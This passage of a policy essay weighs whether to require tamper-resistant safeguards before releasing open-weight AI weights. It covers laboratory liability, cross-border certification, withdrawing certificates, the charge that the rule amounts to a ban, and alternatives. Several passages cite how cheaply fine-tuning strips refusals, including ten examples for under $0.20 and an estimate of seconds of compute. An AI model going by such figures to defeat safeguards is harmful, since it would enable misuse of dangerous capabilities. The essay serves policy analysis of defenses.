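Liability for a wrong pass is harder to settle. SB 1047's threshold for a critical cyberattack was $500 million of damage. If a mistaken certificate had a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to that much damage, full liability would cost the laboratory $500,000 on average, more than twice its fee. Laboratories would then leave the market, charge far more or fail almost every model. With no liability, a careless laboratory would risk only its reputation.

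A sensible compromise would hold laboratories liable for negligence or concealment, such as skipping required attacks or leaving a successful one out of the report. They shouldn't be liable just because someone later breaks the model's safeguards, since even a careful laboratory will sometimes miss a weakness. The developer should remain responsible for its decision to release the weights. If a certificate protected the developer from lawsuits, the developer would have less reason to report problems it had found but the laboratory had missed.

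### Certificates from other countries

An open-weight model is available everywhere on the day of its release, so testing it separately in each country would multiply the cost without giving any country much control. Common Criteria is a partial precedent for sharing results. Its member countries accept one another's certificates, but generally only at lower levels of assurance. Recognition at higher levels depends on narrower agreements, mainly in Europe, because governments are less willing to rely on foreign laboratories when national security is at stake, as it would be with dangerous AI models.

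Getting access to the weights would be another obstacle. A Chinese developer may not want to send unreleased weights to an American government laboratory, and China's proposed export ban on AI that generates malicious software might prevent it. American officials might be just as reluctant to accept a certificate from a Beijing laboratory. For now, foreign users of DeepSeek's models must rely on the company's own decision or test the models themselves. ChinaTechNews suggests that organisations subject to laws such as the EU's AI Act may still need independent testing before using the weights in high-risk applications.

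Countries could start by recognising each other's measurements while still making their own decisions. A laboratory would report that the cheapest successful attack cost $40,000, say, and each government would compare that figure with the attack budget it had set. To build confidence in the figures, laboratories in different countries could test the same public models and compare results, without anyone having to share unreleased weights. Foreign observers could later attend tests in the developer's own country, as long as they could choose some of the attacks.

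### Withdrawing a certificate

A regulator would have to withdraw a certificate if someone found an attack that worked within the certified budget. The UK AI Security Institute notes that stopping downloads can still slow a model's spread. Developers can also make a withdrawn model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Ordinary users would switch, but someone who wants the dangerous ability has no reason to.

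A popular model may have thousands of adapted copies under other names, and a hosting site would have to work out which ones share the broken safeguard. Techniques for tracing which model a copy came from, or for marking a model's weights, could help with honest users, though AISI expects that people could get around them with some effort.

The announcement is risky because attackers would learn from it that a cheap method exists. The regulator could first warn hosting sites and cloud companies in confidence, give them a few days to act, and then publish the cost and type of the attack without the details. If the researchers who found the attack had already published it, secrecy would achieve nothing and the regulator should act at once.

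The laboratory that issued the original report should not decide whether to withdraw the certificate, since it would be judging its own mistake. The regulator should check whether the laboratory missed the same attack in other models. If it did, those models' certificates need review too, starting with any model whose developer has not yet published the weights.

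## Would the requirement amount to a ban on open weights?

If every dangerous model failed the tamper-resistance test, accredited laboratories would have little to certify, and the requirement would in effect prohibit the release of those models' weights. Iaso (2026) makes this charge most bluntly in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, arguing that advocating "what amounts to a ban" on open-weight models is advocating a ban.

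Iaso was responding to a dispute from July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the strength of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, alarmed Silicon Valley and prompted an industry campaign to defend open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies behind the campaign's open letter. Anthropic did not sign it. In the company's reply, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban but wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Masnick (2026) argued in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company's conditions would still ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

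Amodei asked for tests of dangerous abilities, which a developer can pass by publishing a model that isn't dangerous. The charge of banning open weights is more serious against a tamper-resistance requirement, because developers would need a safeguard that may not exist yet.

### When a condition becomes a prohibition

Let *D* be the most dangerous performance an attacker can get from a model, *T* the capability threshold, *d* the cost of the tampering its safeguard survives, and *B* the attack budget. The rule blocks release if

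> *D* ≥ *T* and *d* < *B*.

If *B* is larger than any *d* that anyone has achieved, the second condition is true of every model. The rule then bans the release of any model with *D* ≥ *T*, even if it is worded as a permission.

In biology, the highest *d* demonstrated so far is about $200, and later tests cast doubt on that figure. Cybersecurity has no comparable figure. With any budget above $200, the requirement would therefore prohibit releasing the weights of models above the threshold, at least for now. Whether that amounts to a ban on open weights depends on how many models are above the threshold.

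### Three rules applied to current models

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, tracks which developers have safeguards that resist fine-tuning. In July 2026, its *AI Safety Index* (2026) recorded "no tamper-resistant safeguards" for the published weights of six companies: Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral. It did not mention tamper resistance for OpenAI's gpt-oss or Google's Gemma, but the previous edition had recorded no such safeguards for those models either.

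The index therefore lists no developer whose open-weight models have such a safeguard. But its entries are based on company documents, not on test attacks against the models. Most of the links lead to download pages, and the one for Mistral leads to a Google search. The institute also did not include Tencent among the nine companies it graded, and it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Tencent released Hy4, which was trained on filtered data.

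The table applies three versions of the requirement to some current models. The small budget is $200, and the large one is the $50,000 of computing in the invented rule. "Dangerous" means at or above an absolute threshold such as OpenAI's High level. The entries are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Model | All models, $200 | Dangerous models only, $200 | Dangerous models only, $50,000 |
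|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Fails | Exempt | Exempt |
| Inkling | Fails | Probably exempt | Probably exempt |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 | Fail | Exempt if below the threshold, otherwise fail | Exempt if below the threshold, otherwise fail |
| Hy4 | Refusals fail; nobody has published a test of the filter | Exempt if below the threshold, otherwise unknown | Exempt if below the threshold, otherwise probably fails |
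| Filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* | May pass in biology | Exempt | Exempt |

If the rule covered every model, critics would be right that it amounts to a ban, even if models only had to withstand $200 worth of tampering. In *TamperBench*, tampering removed refusals from models with as few as 0.6 billion weights, so a student who had trained a small chatbot could not publish it. A drafter could avoid this by testing for dangerous knowledge instead of refusals, because a weak model would pass by having nothing dangerous to reveal. But that test would in effect restore a capability threshold.

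If the requirement has a threshold, a model's outcome depends mostly on which side it falls. OpenAI's own worst-case test put gpt-oss below the company's High capability threshold. Inkling's position is less certain because Thinking Machines compared it with other open-weight models rather than with a fixed level of danger.

The leading Chinese models are even harder to classify. OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology by August 2025, so if open-weight models lag in biology by the four to eight months they do in general, they may have reached that level by April 2026. Only a worst-case fine-tuning test of each model could show whether it has.

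Raising the budget from $200 to $50,000 changes the result only for a dangerous model with a safeguard better than refusals. Hy4 might be such a model, but most current releases would either be exempt under both budgets or fail under both.

The table also shows only one point in time. A fixed threshold covers more models as AI improves, so a rule that blocks few releases this year could block every leading release within a year or two. Small and specialised models would remain legal, but the rule would amount to a ban for companies that want to compete with the best closed models and for researchers who want to study models that capable.

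### What opponents think would be lost

People had an earlier version of the same argument over SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for the risk from some models that other people had modified. After testing its model, a company still cannot foresee everything others will do with it, so it might decide not to publish even if the state never blocked a release. Just Security links the backlash against the bill to the Biden administration's decision to leave open models out of its later export rule.

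A numerical attack budget would remove some of that uncertainty, because a developer would know in advance what its safeguard had to withstand, but this helps only if the developer can build a safeguard that meets it.

In *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of its 2024 report on open models, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration said that restrictions would reduce the transparency of advanced models and slow research on safety and interpretability (how models work internally). It said they could also push investment and talent into more permissive countries. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who study the governance of open models, told the agency that several kinds of research on interpretability, security and safety need the weights. Another commenter gave the example of researchers with the weights of Mistral 7B who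 had found a way to fine-tune it with a tenth of the computing power.

Research on tamper resistance has itself benefited from open weights. Qi and colleagues could expose the weaknesses of two defenses, TAR and RepNoise, because the developers had published the weights of the defended models. If only companies and approved laboratories had held those weights, the original claims might have gone unchallenged for longer.

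NTIA also acknowledged that restrictions on particular classes of model might do less harm than broad ones. A rule with a threshold would leave researchers the thousands of models already available and deny them only new, dangerous ones. That would still be a loss, because safeguards that work on small models may behave differently on large ones.

The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) emphasizes competition more. Its signatories argue that open weights let a small company build on an advanced model without training one or paying the highest prices, and that they keep customers from depending on one supplier. They also argue that a few closed models would become single points of failure, but they concede that modified versions of open models are hard to trace or reverse.

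A tamper-resistance requirement would add to this concern because it treats open and closed models differently. If two companies had equally dangerous models, the one that offered an API could keep selling access, while the one that wanted to publish its weights would have to withhold them. The difference has a safety reason, but it also gives closed developers a commercial advantage. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow. The letter's signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and cloud companies rent computers to them.

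Countries without their own advanced models could lose the most. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a study that found only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of them with the chips AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the measured computing power in the world's large AI clusters. A country without such clusters cannot train an advanced model, but it can download a smaller one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs. If it loses that option, it may have to send its data to a foreign provider.

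Gomes also expects restrictions to move risk instead of reducing it, as users turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips and providers outside Western regulation. The evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. This evidence is indirect, because it shows that people evade other restrictions on AI but doesn't measure what happens when a developer withholds the weights of one dangerous model.

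Gomes also argues that restricting weights misses the real weakness, which is fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues had earlier undone the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten harmful examples and spending less than $0.20. But a provider can close such a service, and the Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer admits new users.

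Gomes would move control into the hardware, with chips that record training runs and limit unapproved work. This might expose large projects, but removing refusals takes very little computation. One pass through 64 examples of 200 tokens on a model with 70 billion weights needs

> 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 12,800 ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁵ operations,

or about ten seconds on one H100 chip at the speed assumed earlier. A limit low enough to stop that would stop ordinary work as well. Existing chips would also lack the controls, a problem that Gomes acknowledges.

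### What supporters reply

Supporters answer that a rule with a capability threshold would not affect most open-weight models. Anthropic calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good", and Amodei welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from startups and universities. This is a good answer to the claim that the requirement would end open AI, but a weaker one to concerns about the future, because the level of ability considered dangerous today may be ordinary in two years.

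Supporters of the requirement can also accept the word "ban" and argue that if a model could help someone start a pandemic and nobody can build a lasting safeguard, that is a reason to withhold the model. Regulators wouldn't let an engineer open an unsafe bridge just because nobody had a safer design.

That defence depends on whether wide access helps attackers more than defenders. The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those their attackers use. Amodei doubts this in biology, where an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while developing a defence could take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. The signatories have a better case in cybersecurity, because companies can repair flaws quickly. The case for a prohibition is therefore much stronger for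 biological threats than for most cyber threats.

A legislator who wants to ban open weights should write an explicit ban. A requirement that no developer can meet hides that choice from voters, who may believe that companies are failing to use protections that already exist. A ban on releasing the weights of models above a stated level of danger, with an exemption for any model that passes a tamper-resistance test, would have the same effect today and would be easier to debate.

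Supporters also reply that a developer could still offer the model through an API or to vetted researchers, an approach NTIA calls structured access.

This would preserve much of the research, provided that the developer doesn't choose only friendly researchers, but much less of the competition. A hospital using an API could not keep patient records on its own computers, and a startup would depend on a supplier that might raise prices or withdraw the model. Countries worried about dependence on foreign companies would gain little.

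### Enforcement across borders

An event in June 2026 showed that a hosted model is much easier to control than one with open weights. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

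Neither step would have worked on a published model. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risk from open weights, but only at chokepoints where a government can enforce them. Four are worth considering.

Publishing weights online makes them available in every country at once, so a requirement that developers must meet before release is in effect an export control that applies equally to allies and enemies. The government can enforce it against developers within its reach, but not against those in other countries.

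Amodei supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, partly because they make it harder to train dangerous models where American law doesn't apply. These restrictions would do little to prevent tampering, since an attacker can fine-tune many published models on one rented server.

**Hosting sites and cloud companies.** Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urges policymakers to recognise the role of firms that provide access to models. A cloud company that runs Kimi K3 for customers can watch for abuse, but it can't monitor copies that people run privately.

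A government could forbid companies from using models that haven't passed a tamper-resistance test. Amodei objects that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so such a ban would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. The ban might still put pressure on foreign developers who want American customers.

Opponents doubt that the requirement would matter while other countries keep publishing open-weight models. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce Department's order and advertised it as a model any company could download and run. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most capable open-weight models are already Chinese. Masnick argues that American restrictions would guarantee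 that developers build the next generation of software on foreign models.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* frames the issue as whether restricting one provider controls an ability or only makes some people look elsewhere for it. The lag between closed and open-weight models suggests that a rule in one country would delay access to cyber abilities by about four to seven months at most, and only when it stops a model that is ahead of foreign releases.

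However, foreign releases may also face limits. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on AI technology that would include open-weight models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Xi Jinping both encouraged open source and called for "security and controllability" in a July speech, and concludes that China has not decided how to balance them. DeepSeek's draft tiers, whatever their current status, suggest that at least one major developer expects limits.

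Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten it too. Agreement on cyber abilities seems less likely, since governments use them against one another.

US courts could also strike down the requirement. Some commenters to NTIA argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for source code, but others disagreed. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. For a release gate, sensible protections would include published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a quick appeal. A test that no developer could pass would probably be harder to defend in court than one that some had passed.

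### Options short of a strict gate

A regulator could require developers to report a safeguard's durability without setting a pass mark. Before releasing a model above the capability threshold, the developer would pay for an independent test and publish the cost of the cheapest successful attack. A company could still release a model whose safeguard was defeated by a $40 attack, but it would have to disclose that result, and customers, insurers and hosting sites could respond to it.

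No developer would face an impossible condition, so this option fully answers the charge that the requirement is a ban. It also leaves research and most competition intact, although the test would cost at least the $122,000 in computing and wages estimated earlier. But a developer willing to accept bad publicity could still release weights that are easy to tamper with. NTIA also points out, in its discussion of government monitoring, that compulsory disclosure can be costly for small firms and can expose proprietary information. A capability threshold would spare most small firms, and developers could publish the cost of an attack without describing their training methods.

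Another option is to delay publication. In a comment to NTIA, Anthony Barrett recommended that developers first offer restricted access and publish the weights only after enough time had passed without substantial risks or harms emerging. A fixed delay is simpler. The developer could offer the model through an API immediately and publish the weights after, say, three months, without proving that any safeguard lasts.

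The length of the delay matters because other developers are catching up. If other open-weight developers trail the closed frontier by four to seven months, a company that waited three months to publish a frontier model would still be one to four months ahead of them. After six months, it would be anywhere from one month ahead to two months behind. With a long delay, the company would therefore lose its lead and defenders would gain little extra time, unless foreign developers waited too.

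A delay, like any other gain in time, helps more in cybersecurity than in biology. A danger that never showed up through an API might also appear once someone fine-tuned the weights.

The regulator could instead adopt the strict requirement now but let it take effect only once a safeguard had met it. Developers would never face a standard known to be impossible to meet, and companies that want to invest in durable safeguards would know the standard in advance. Until then, the rule could require a worst-case fine-tuning test and a public durability report.

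The condition that triggers the requirement would need careful drafting. A safeguard that works on a model with 7 billion weights shouldn't trigger the requirement for models a hundred times as large. A safeguard that one company owns and refuses to license shouldn't trigger it either, because a closed developer could then invent a safeguard and use the law to shut out its open competitors. A reasonable condition might require the safeguard to pass tests in two laboratories, on a model of the relevant size, using a method that every developer may use. It could also limit the computation the safeguard needs, perhaps to 1 per cent of the computation used in training. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* used less than that.

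As with the planned change described earlier, some developers would have a reason not to look for such a method. Public funding could make up for this, because government-funded researchers would have no release of their own to protect. Hedlin wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

The table compares the three options against the main objections and against the concern that led supporters to propose a gate.

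| Concern | Durability report, no pass mark | Delayed release | Gate that starts once a method passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can meet the condition | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Researchers lose access to weights | Answered | They wait, unless vetted earlier | Answered until the gate starts; some models blocked afterwards |
| Closed companies gain power | Mostly answered | Partly, if the delay is short | Partly, if every developer may use the method |
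| Foreign releases continue | Domestic developers can still compete | Domestic developers may lose their lead | No disadvantage until the gate starts |
| A dangerous model becomes public | Not answered | Postponed by months | Not answered until the gate starts |

While no safeguard can pass the tamper-resistance test, none of the three options would stop a developer from publishing a model that could help kill thousands of people. A regulator who chose one could also prohibit publishing the weights of any model whose worst-case test showed that level of danger. This prohibition would cover far fewer models than a requirement set at the ordinary capability threshold, and their developers could still offer restricted access. Without agreement from other countries, its effect would last no longer than it took developers elsewhere to catch up with those it stopped.
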